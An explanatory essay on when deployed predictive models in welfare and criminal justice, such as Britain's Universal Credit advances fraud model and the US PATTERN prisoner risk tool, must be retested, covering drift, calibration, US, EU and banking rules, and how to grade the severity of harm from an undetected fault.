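# When a deployed AI system must be retested: setting revalidation thresholds by severity of harm in welfare and criminal justice

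## What revalidation is and what can set it off

Revalidation is a full retest of a predictive model already in use, ending in a decision to keep, change, restrict or stop using it. Government agencies use such models to estimate, for example, which welfare claims are fraudulent or which prisoners will be arrested again after release. Before launch, the agency tests its model on past cases whose outcomes it already knows. The conditions that produced those cases keep changing after launch, but the model stays the same.

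A full test of a deployed system takes too much money and skilled labour to run every week, but an agency that waits for obvious trouble may wait years. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes silent failures, in which a system keeps running and returns valid-looking answers while the answers get worse. The usual remedy is a trigger, which is a date, event or measurement fixed in advance that makes a new test compulsory. How sensitive the trigger should be depends on severity, meaning how serious the harm from an undetected fault would be, how many people it would reach and how far it could be undone. A stale fraud model can leave a family unable to pay the rent, so it needs a more sensitive trigger than a music service whose stale recommendations annoy listeners.

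### A benefit claim and a prisoner

Ruth, an invented claimant, has lost her job and applied for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. She cannot wait for the first payment, so she asks for an advance. Before paying it, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs her request through a model. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool from December 2025, the model was trained on the outcomes of past advances and uses her claim data to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the probability is high enough, the request goes to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines it. A random control group of requests goes into the same queue, and the employee sees neither the score nor whether the model referred the case. In 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective at finding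 fraud risk as random selection. The reviews also delay payments to honest claimants. When an employee approved a request that the model had rated high-risk, the money arrived a median of one day later than it did for requests that went straight through.

Daniel, also invented, is 33 and in an American federal prison. The Bureau of Prisons scores him with PATTERN, a points system that grew out of the First Step Act, a 2018 prison reform law. On the Bureau's *Male PATTERN Risk Scoring* form, he gets 21 points for his age, 24 for his criminal record and 1 for a single old disciplinary report. He loses 2 for a high-school diploma and 3 for the one programme he has completed. His total of 41 makes him medium risk, which starts at 40 for men on this scale in the Bureau's *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3*. If he had completed a second programme, he would have scored 38 and been low risk.

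Those points affect how soon Daniel can be released. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of successful participation in programmes. Those who stay at minimum or low risk earn 5 days more, which adds up to 60 days over twelve periods. Daniel scores 19 on a separate scale for violent reoffending, which is low, but he needs to be low on both scales. An official looks at Ruth's case and decides it, whereas a rule sets Daniel's credit according to his risk category. Officials exercised most of the human judgement in his case earlier, when they chose the points and the cut-offs.

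Both models could pass a sound test and go wrong afterwards, at any link in this chain. A redesigned claim form might leave blank a field that Ruth's score depends on. The claimants might change; DWP has spent years moving people from tax credits onto Universal Credit. Or the meaning of the recorded outcome might change. PATTERN's general scale counts a man as a reoffender if police rearrest him, or he returns to federal custody, within three years. If police start making fewer arrests for the same conduct, a man who scores 41 points will be less likely to be counted as a reoffender than before, even if he behaves the same way. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that a model can be accurate about rearrest and quite inaccurate about crime, because arrest rates differ by race even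 for offences that people of different races commit at similar rates.

Some of the better evidence on which link fails most often comes from medicine. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical models, all unchanged during the study, in one large healthcare organisation. Declining performance was more consistently associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patients. The study is small, and its findings may not carry over to a benefits office, but they are a reason to check for changes in how data reaches a system as well as changes in the population.

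### Validation, monitoring, revalidation, retraining

People in this field use these words loosely. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe common terminology as "nascent" and define monitoring to include any type of measurement after deployment. Narrower definitions are more useful for setting revalidation triggers.

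Validation tests whether a model does its job well enough for a stated use, before anyone uses it. The use matters because a model good enough to choose which requests an employee reads may be far from good enough to refuse them. In banking, where validation is an old practice, it covers more than a score on a test set. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it includes examining the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and comparing its outputs with real outcomes.

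Monitoring is the routine measurement done between full tests, such as tracking the monthly hit rate among referrals or the share of blank fields. It takes little effort but is incomplete. It can show that a measure has changed without showing why, or whether the model is still fit for its use. Revalidation tests that fitness again with current data, and someone must make a decision based on the result.

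Retraining means fitting the model again on newer data. It produces a different model that has not yet been tested. Retraining sometimes fixes the problem that monitoring found, but agencies are tempted to assume it always will. *Emerging algorithmic bias* examined models predicting readmission, death and pneumonia among patients, and in all three the gap in accuracy between women and men widened over time. Updating brought the gap back to roughly its starting size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model and did nothing for it in the pneumonia model. Someone who retrained all three without testing them again would have assumed that all three were fixed. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) lists computing, engineering effort and operational risk among the drawbacks of retraining too often.

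### The decision cut-off and the revalidation threshold

The revalidation threshold can be confused with the decision cut-off, which is the score above which an agency flags someone or classes them as high risk. Daniel's cut-off was 40 points. The revalidation threshold is the value of some monitored quantity, or of the estimated probability that the model has a fault, at which a new test of the model becomes compulsory. For example, an agency might decide to retest PATTERN if predicted rearrests exceeded actual ones by more than a fifth. That comparison requires the records of thousands of released prisoners, so Daniel's score alone could not trigger a retest.

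Moving a decision cut-off changes who bears the consequences of a score even if the scoring stays the same, so it is a change to the system that should be reviewed. The US attorney general moved PATTERN's cut-offs for general reoffending in April 2022. Such a change can put a prisoner whose score is near a cut-off into a different category without the prisoner having done anything.

### Drift, and why a good ranking can hide it

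Drift is change over time in the people a model scores, or in how their characteristics relate to the outcome. If X is what the model knows about a person and Y is the outcome, the first kind of drift is a change in the mix of people, P(X), while the chance of the outcome for a person with given characteristics, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, more young people claim benefits, but a young claimant in given circumstances is no more likely to commit fraud than before. The model's individual predictions may remain accurate, but more of its cases will be of the kinds that were least common in its training data. In the second kind, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the same answers on a claim form carry a different risk than before. Researchers usually call this concept drift, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) rates it as perhaps the hardest kind to adapt to, because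 P(Y|X) is what a predictive model is built to estimate. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt change, change that builds up in small steps, and the return of old patterns.

Whether anyone notices depends on what they measure, and two measures matter most. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches the rate at which the outcome happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the people it puts at 30% will have the outcome. AUC depends only on how the model ranks people. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) points out, in a discussion of criminal justice tools, that AUC carries no information about the accuracy of the predicted score itself.

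In an invented example, a fraud model sorts 1,200 claims into two bands. At launch, 200 of the claims are wrong and 1,000 are sound. Later, the number of wrong claims in each band halves, and the sound claims do not change.

| Band | Predicted risk | Wrong claims at launch | Wrong claims later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 50% | 100 of 200 (50%) | 50 of 150 (33%) |
| Lower | 10% | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 50 of 950 (5%) |

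The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen wrong claim above a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counted as half. Half of the wrong claims are in the upper band and nine-tenths of the sound ones are in the lower, so the model ranks 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of pairs correctly. Another 50% of pairs tie, which adds 25% and brings the AUC to 0.70. Both fractions are the same after the fall, so the AUC does not change, even though the model now predicts 170 wrong claims when there are 100.

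This matters little if the department only has staff to check the riskiest claims it can find, because the order is as good as ever. It matters a lot if the department chose 50% as its cut-off because it thought an even chance of fraud justified holding up a payment, since it now holds up two honest claimants for every wrong claim. Writers disagree for the same reason about how to classify a fall in the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) groups it with the milder kind of drift, on the ground that the boundary between the classes stays valid. For anyone who acts on the probability, it belongs with the second form, because the risk for an upper-band claim has fallen from one in two to one in three.

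Base rates do fall like this. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) compares Universal Credit in the financial years ending 2022 and 2026. The share of reviews that found the claimant did not qualify at all fell from 12.5% to 7.0%, while the share of claims with an overpayment fell only from 24% to 21%. Overpayments fell from 14.7% of spending to 8.5%, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2026). None of these figures covers advances. The size of the drift depends on the outcome a model predicts. The base rate would have dropped by more than two-fifths for a model of outright ineligibility, but by an eighth for a model of any overpayment.

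In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) used records on 1,057 people from Chicago. They trained models on people born from 1979 to 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. Their fuller model's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.730 to 0.712, but the model overpredicted the younger group's arrests by about 56%.

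The invented fraud model can easily be repaired by relabeling its 50% band as 33%. This is recalibration, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) explains that the standard methods rescale the scores but leave people in the same order. Recalibration would not have been enough in Chicago, where the weights of individual risk factors had also changed. Family poverty was linked to more arrests in the older group but had no clear link to them in the younger group. When Montana and colleagues retrained the fuller model on the younger group, only 64% of the people in its top quarter of risk were also in the old model's top quarter. Some of that difference must be noise in a sample this small, but the nearly steady AUC still did not mean that the old model was picking out the right people.

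### Dates, changes and measurements

The simplest trigger is a date, such as a yearly test regardless of what has happened. Its main advantage is that nobody has to suspect a problem first. The law requires a yearly test of PATTERN, and the first report, in January 2021, revealed discrepancies in how the tool's items had been scored, coded and specified, which led to the tool's reconstruction. These errors dated from the tool's development rather than from later drift, so a monitor built to detect change could easily have missed them.

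If a system is retested only on set dates, a problem that starts the day after a test can go unnoticed until the next one. Even a recent report may rest on old evidence, because outcomes take time to observe. The National Institute of Justice's August 2024 report covers people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019. Nobody has settled the right interval between tests, and Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the field's open questions. Having no retest date at all is worse. New York City's tool for predicting missed court appearances dates from 2003, and the city used it without an update until 2020.

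A change trigger calls for revalidation when someone alters the model, the law, the data source or the use. Examples include retraining, a new cut-off, or a plan to run Ruth's model on a different benefit. This kind of trigger suits abrupt drift and needs no outcome data. If Parliament rewrites the earnings rules from 1 April, DWP knows on 31 March that its existing records reflect the old rules. But many changes come unannounced. Fraudsters change tactics without notice, and slow social change of the kind seen in Chicago has no single event to set off the trigger. Even changes inside an organisation may go unrecorded. Kopanitsa describes changes to workflows, data availability and system settings in clinical use as common and often undocumented.

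A measurement trigger fires when a monitored quantity crosses its revalidation threshold. It can catch slow and unannounced changes that the other two triggers miss, provided the agency monitors the right quantity. An agency that tracked only AUC in Chicago would have seen a fall of 0.018 and probably done nothing. In the clinical systems, too, calibration often drifted before the ranking did. Missing inputs and late data gave early warning there, while outcome records were not yet up to date.

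Measurements also raise false alarms. Accuracy and precision (the share of flagged cases that turn out to be right) both change with the base rate, so an alarm tied to either can go off when the classifier sorts cases as well as ever. In the invented example, precision in the upper band fell from a half to a third only because the base rate changed. There is little field evidence on which alarms work. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources proposed a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 9 evaluated it in live use and 45 offered no formal evaluation.

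A measurement trigger needs a numerical threshold. DWP retrains its advances model after "a significant reduction in performance", or when a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities, but its public record gives no figure for either. Two competent analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same fall in performance called for retraining.

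## What current rules require and what they leave undecided

DWP might have left a figure out of its public record because the law already supplied one. US federal agencies, AI developers in the European Union and large US banks all have official rules or guidance on checking a system after launch. None of these three regimes is British, but they show what a legal answer can look like. The same questions apply to each: what triggers a retest, whether the duty grows with the severity of harm, and who sets the figure.

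### US federal agencies

The main rules for federal agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) covers AI that federal agencies build, buy or use, except national security systems. It does not bind the states and counties that run most American criminal courts and many benefit programmes.

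The stricter duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that many uses meet this test, including deciding applications for benefits, deciding whether people remain eligible, detecting fraud and setting penalties. The presumption also covers determinations about recidivism, sentencing, parole, probation and bail.

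An agency official can rebut the presumption by documenting why a particular use does not fit the definition and notifying the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. That would be hard to do for Daniel's score, since a rule turns his risk category directly into credit. It would be easier to argue for Ruth's model, if it were American. OMB says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but also that AI can form part of a benefits process without being a principal basis for the outcome. An official could therefore argue that the employee's review, not the score, is the basis for refusing Ruth an advance. But the score puts her request in the queue, so it is a principal basis for the delay even if not for the refusal.

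M-25-21 requires an agency to complete an impact assessment before launching a high-impact use. The assessment must include a schedule for periodic reassessments, with dates chosen by the agency, and a plan for reassessing the system after any "significant modification".

OMB defines a significant modification broadly, as an update to the AI, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. Running Ruth's model on a different benefit would qualify. Moving PATTERN's cut-offs, as the attorney general did before this memo existed, probably would too. Slow drift is harder to fit under the definition, because a social trend is hard to describe as an update. In Chicago, the link between family poverty and arrest weakened without anyone updating anything.

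OMB relies on monitoring to detect that kind of change. Agencies must test high-impact systems and have people review them periodically, "where feasible", in a way designed to detect changes in the system, its context or its data. OMB does not specify which monitoring result should lead to a full retest. Its closest provision requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but does not say what measurement would show this.

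The duty to discontinue is firmer for procedural failures. If a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, such as completing an impact assessment, the agency must safely stop it. But the memo sets no level of inaccuracy at which an agency must stop using a model.

Under OMB's M-25-21, the severity of possible harm mostly determines whether a use counts as high-impact, and therefore whether the required practices apply. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that M-25-21 merged the 2024 memo's separate categories for systems affecting rights and systems affecting safety. OMB tells agencies to keep their practices proportionate to the anticipated risk, but it does not grade high-impact uses by severity. A parole tool and a tool that removes names from documents face the same list of practices if both are high-impact.

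The agency also sets any numerical threshold. One official signs to accept the risk, and OMB wants that official to be at the lowest appropriate level and ideally accountable for what the system is meant to achieve. Before the official signs, an agency reviewer who had no part in developing the system comments on it but cannot veto the decision. The chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system, including monitoring, after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary.

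### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies, found that compliance varied widely. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor reported full compliance for its only high-impact use, a tool that strips personal information from records. NASA also had one high-impact use, but had not finished its monitoring protocols or its independent review.

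The departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security (DHS) had posted no updated inventory. The Justice Department includes the Bureau of Prisons, which scores Daniel, and Health and Human Services oversees Medicaid, so evidence was missing where this subject most needs it. The departments may have done the required work, but outsiders could not check. The summary of *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, October 2026) says that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

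Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying systems. The Department of Energy decided that both of its deployed high-impact uses, two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, were no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These may well have been sensible corrections, but an agency that reclassifies a system this way no longer has to apply any of the minimum practices to it, including the reassessment schedule. Classification therefore matters more than any other decision in the process.

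Officials can also reasonably differ on whether a use is high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact class. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, however, includes pre-employment screening and hiring. The Small Business Administration, a federal lender, identified no high-impact uses, although loans are on OMB's list too. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general has since called for better classification of such uses. The agency published its first inventory only in March 2026, and its officials could not explain to the GAO, Congress's audit office, why it had not published earlier ones.

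Waivers were rare in April but may become easier to get at DHS, where a directive that took effect in September lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, even a ban on a particular use. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's yearly recertification should still apply to high-impact uses. But Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center told Wilkinson that any capable officer could write a justification explaining away the tension with that policy.

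Even a complete set of inventories would reveal little about revalidation. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* contains nine questions on risk management for deployed high-impact systems. One asks, in multiple-choice form, whether there is a process for ongoing monitoring, but none asks when the next reassessment is due, what the agency monitors, or what result would lead it to act. Two agencies could give identical answers even if one retests its fraud model every six months and the other plans to retest every six years.

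### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems by their intended use, and its Annex III lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Another covers systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. The Act counts carrying out criminal penalties as law enforcement, so this entry would probably cover a European prison service's use of a tool like PATTERN. It is less clear whether the benefits entry covers a model like Ruth's, which only selects claims for a fraud check. This question resembles the American argument over what counts as a principal basis.

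A provider must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, before launch. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. Providers of benefits and law enforcement systems do the assessment themselves. Among the Annex III uses, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems such as face recognition.

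A substantial modification calls for a new assessment. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, give a change of software architecture as an example and add that a system with a new intended purpose counts as a new system (European Union, 2024). For systems that keep learning after launch, the European Union's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment from counting as substantial modifications. This exception is reasonable if the first assessment covered the range of models the system might become. Otherwise, a retrained model can enter service without the new test it ought to have.

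In both cases the trigger is a change to the system or its purpose. If a benefits model stays the same while its claimants change, the model has not been modified, so no new conformity assessment is due however wrong its predictions become. As in the US, monitoring has to detect the problem. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and to evaluate whether it still complies. The monitoring must be proportionate to the system's risks, so severity matters among high-risk systems as well as in deciding which systems are high-risk. The article does not specify how much more monitoring a greater risk requires.

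The original EU Act called for the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, which could have filled in some of this detail. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed that power. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The stated reason is to let providers fit plans to their own organisations. A binding template could have required every provider to state a numerical threshold, even if it did not set one itself.

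The same regulation postponed the main high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The monitoring duty in Article 72 was not postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk were, so the duty has little practical effect until those rules apply.

The Act applies to systems already in service on that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Regardless of any design change, providers and public authorities must bring high-risk systems meant for public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030. A benefits office could therefore launch a model in 2026, leave its design alone, and have no obligations under these rules for about four years. An office that sees its model deteriorating through drift has a reason to put off rebuilding it, because a significant design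 change would end the exemption.

### US banks

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance covers how effort should increase with importance more fully than either M-25-21 or the AI Act does.

The central idea is materiality, which combines a model's exposure with its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. Purpose is what the model is for, which the bank judges qualitatively. A model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements is generally considered riskier than one that does not. High exposure or an important purpose is enough by itself to justify closer oversight, so a bank cannot dismiss a model with a critical purpose just because the sums involved are small.

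The bank may need to do little more with an immaterial model than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A material model calls for more rigorous testing and validation. The regulators distinguish materiality from inherent risk, which depends on the model's complexity, assumptions and data. This distinction is also useful outside banking, because a simple, well-understood model can still do great damage if it decides who receives welfare payments.

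Materiality differs from severity of harm in welfare and criminal justice. SR 26-2 defines model risk by adverse financial consequences and measures exposure by the bank's own business decisions. If a model wrongly refuses a few hundred small loans, the exposure is low, however much the refusals harm the applicants. Other laws protect borrowers, but a benefits agency that copied the banking formula unchanged would measure the harm to its budget and miss most of the harm to claimants.

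SR 26-2 sets no interval for revalidation. Timing and frequency depend on the model's purpose and method, how often the bank changes it, the limits of the data and "other practical constraints". The bank compares predictions with outcomes and may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model if deviations persist and fall outside its "established performance thresholds", which the bank sets itself. Independent experts are supposed to challenge the bank's choices and have enough standing to force changes. M-25-21 gives its internal reviewers less standing.

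The bank guidance is the most developed of the three regimes but the least binding, because it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also cites a 2025 clarification that community banks did not have to validate their models every year.

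### The numbers in the texts

All three documents contain plenty of numbers. The table gives those that come closest to a rule about retesting.

| Rules | Numbers in the text | Who sets the retest date | Who sets the performance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | 365 days to adopt the practices; 30 days to report a waiver; yearly waiver renewal | The agency | The agency |
| AI Act, as amended | Compliance dates in 2027, 2028 and 2030 | The provider | The provider |
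| SR 26-2 | $30 billion in assets, above which the guidance is most relevant | The bank | The bank |

Two passages come close to specifying when a deployed system must be retested, but neither does. Theph­rase "Annually and 30-days after significant modifications", in the table of deadlines at the end of M-25-21, sets when agencies must report waivers and classification decisions to OMB. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before launch against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the providers themselves have defined beforehand. The Act does not use those thresholds to determine when a deployed system must be tested again.

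General rules can reasonably leave out a figure for the permitted fall in accuracy. M-25-21 covers both software that helps doctors read breast scans and software that assesses prisoners, and no single figure would suit both. Bank regulators similarly warn that a practice suited to one bank may be wrong for another. An interval between tests is easier to legislate, at least for a single tool. Congress set one in the First Step Act, which requires a yearly test of PATTERN.

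That case supports letting each agency choose its own threshold, but not letting it go without one or keep it secret. OMB could ask on its reporting form what result would make a retest compulsory, and leave the answer to the agency. Currently, an agency can comply with M-25-21 even if it waits to set its threshold until it has seen the results and knows which threshold would be convenient.

### Systems that run only on written rules

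These open-ended duties do not cover many government systems, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Suppose a benefits calculator refuses everyone whose income is above a limit set by its programmers. If they enter the wrong limit after the law changes, it might refuse thousands of eligible families. M-25-21 would require no impact assessment, reassessment schedule or monitoring for this calculator, though other laws and the right to appeal would still apply.

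Whether the exclusion applies depends on where a system's rules come from. OMB specifies that no system is too simple to count as AI, so a short list of points can qualify. PATTERN's developers derived its points from data on released prisoners, which probably brings it within the definition. If a committee had chosen the same points from experience, the form could look identical and give Daniel the same 41 points, but fall outside the definition.

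Bank regulators draw a similar boundary, excluding simple arithmetic and rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. They also exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, saying that both are changing too quickly. The EU draws the boundary somewhat differently. The amended Act's list of technologies for assessment bodies includes expert systems, which reason from knowledge that people have encoded, so a system can count as AI there without learning from data.

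The exclusion has some logic, since a fixed rule does not rely on a statistical pattern that can change and make it less accurate. But a fixed rule can go out of date when the law changes or when another department alters the data it receives, and a family that loses its benefit through an error in a hand-written rule is harmed just as much. An agency that sets its triggers by severity would have to include these systems voluntarily.

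## Grading the harm an undetected fault would do

An agency that wants to set retesting triggers by severity of harm has to grade that severity first. The grader assumes that the system has developed an undetected fault and works out how much harm it would do. This method works for both hand-written rules and trained models. The likelihood of a fault needs a separate estimate, but official schemes often mix the two, with some odd results.

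### Five components of severity

Grading starts with the harm to one person, measured by what that person loses, whereas banks judge materiality starting from their own business decisions. When DWP approves a flagged advance, the median delay is one day, but that figure doesn't show the longest waits, and a claimant whom an employee wrongly refuses gets no advance. Errors in both directions count. If PATTERN began to overstate risk, men like Daniel would lose credit towards release, and if it began to understate risk, some men would leave prison sooner than they should and their victims would bear the harm.

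The next factor is the number of people the fault would affect, which may be far smaller than the number the system scores. For example, a blank field on a claim form might affect only self-employed claimants. A fault that affects 1% of a million claims harms as many people as one that affects every case in a system of 10,000.

The third component is how reversible the harm is. A department can repay money, but nobody can give Daniel back the two months he spent in prison. Harm also becomes harder to reverse as time passes. A missed payment is a nuisance if it arrives within a week, but paying it after an eviction doesn't restore the tenancy.

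A fault also harms more people the longer it runs. Suppose a fault wrongly delays payments to another 200 people each month. If staff find it after one month, it has harmed 200 people, and if they find it after eighteen months, 3,600. How long a fault runs depends on the monitoring, but the agency is grading the system to decide how much monitoring it needs. If good monitoring lowered the grade, the lower grade would justify cutting the monitoring. The agency can avoid this by estimating how long a fault would last without any extra checks.

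The final question is whether the people harmed can contest the result. An appeal can correct one case, and a rise in appeals can alert the agency to a wider fault, but neither happens if people don't know a model was involved. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), written for Australian government agencies, recommends telling people when AI materially influenced an action with a legal or significant effect on them, and how they can challenge it. Even then, appeals are much better at catching individual mistakes than drift. Daniel could notice that his form lists a disciplinary report he never received, but the form would not show him that the whole scale now overpredicts rearrest by half.

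### What wrongful detention does

Harm per person is the component most open to guesswork, so measured harms are valuable. Some of the best measurements concern American bail. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often with a risk score available. *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) reports that in many places the hearing lasts between ten seconds and a few minutes.

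Miami and Philadelphia assign cases to bail judges more or less at random, and some judges detain more people than others, so similar defendants are jailed or released depending on the judge. The estimates that Dobbie and Yang report use this variation to avoid the bias in directly comparing detained and released defendants, since those detained already have longer criminal records. Researchers linked over 300,000 defendants, arrested between 2007 and 2014, to their tax records.

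Three to four years after the hearing, detention had lowered the chance of having a formal job by an estimated 9.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 38% among detained defendants. The standard error is 5.7 points, so the 95% range runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 2. The fall in claims for the earned income tax credit, a wage top-up for low earners, is somewhat better established, at 10.5 points with a standard error of 4.9.

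Dobbie and Yang put the lifetime loss at about $29,000 per person in earnings and benefits. This figure is uncertain because it assumes that the yearly loss continues for the rest of a working life, and because about two-thirds of it comes from an earnings estimate ($948 a year) that is smaller than its standard error ($1,128). Still, even a quarter of the estimated loss would exceed the detained defendants' average income in the year before arrest, which was $4,524.

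These figures suit the grading of risk scores unusually well because the method measures the effect on defendants about whom judges disagree, and a drifting score is likely to matter most for the same borderline people. Many of these people will never be convicted, as was true of over 40% of detained defendants in the two cities.

The evidence on later offending is less settled. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016), an early version of the study behind these estimates, found that detention had no detectable effect on future crime. Dobbie and Yang cite other research in which detention increased people's later involvement with the criminal justice system. A grader could reasonably count the damage to employment and leave out reoffending until the studies agree. The 2016 paper has firmer results on two other points.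 Detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, which also makes the harm hard to contest. It also reduced pre-trial crime and missed court dates, benefits a community would lose if a faulty tool understated risk.

### What losing benefits does

In welfare, the clearest large-scale evidence comes from Indiana, which hired IBM to run its benefit programmes around the 2008 recession. IBM processed applications remotely for two-thirds of the state's counties. Wu reports in *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* that claimants then faced a zero-tolerance policy for errors, demands to resubmit every eligibility document, and long waits on the phone.

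Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used the staggered move to automation to measure its effect, with records on nearly 3 million recipients. One year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in SNAP (help with food), 24% in TANF (cash for poor families) and 4% in Medicaid (health insurance). They attribute the differences largely to how hard each programme made it for existing recipients to prove again that they qualified. Enrolment fell more in poorer counties. The burdens deterred less needy people from joining but pushed out needier people who were already enrolled, a pattern that an average would have hidden.

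Wu and Meyer found that much of the decline in Medicaid enrollment persisted after Indiana had disbanded the system. Grading by the first-year fall alone would have missed this and ranked Medicaid last. Removing a faulty system doesn't put people back on the rolls, so a grader shouldn't mark a harm as reversible just because the agency can switch the software off.

The study is a limited guide to severity because it counts enrolment and doesn't show how many of those households were still eligible or what they went without. Indiana's failure also came from procedures rather than drift in a predictive model. But a stale fraud model that sent too many honest claimants for document checks could push them out of the programme in the same way.

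### Two government schemes

Australian officials grade a proposed use of AI with a risk matrix. For each of several kinds of risk, such as discrimination or reduced access to services, they choose a likelihood and a consequence, then look up the result in the matrix. The matrix described here is the pilot version, from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*.

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
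|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The highest rating for any kind of risk becomes the overall rating, and officials who are unsure between two ratings must pick the higher. If every rating is low, they can stop there. Otherwise they must complete a full assessment, change the proposed use or abandon it. A high rating also requires the involvement of a governance body. ACS (2025), the Australian professional association for computing, reports that agencies must review high-rated uses every year.

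The pilot asked officials to rate each risk after allowing for mitigations. Under the current guidance, they rate it before allowing for any new controls, which resolves the circularity over monitoring. The consequence scale is less satisfactory because each level combines several components. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, a severe loss of access to services is widespread and irreversible and affects most users. A fault that permanently harmed forty people would be severe in its irreversibility but minor in the number of users affected. The table also has a row for reputation, where the top level includes a minister losing confidence in the agency. That may matter to the agency, but it isn't a harm to claimants, so it shouldn't affect a grade that decides how soon to retest a model.

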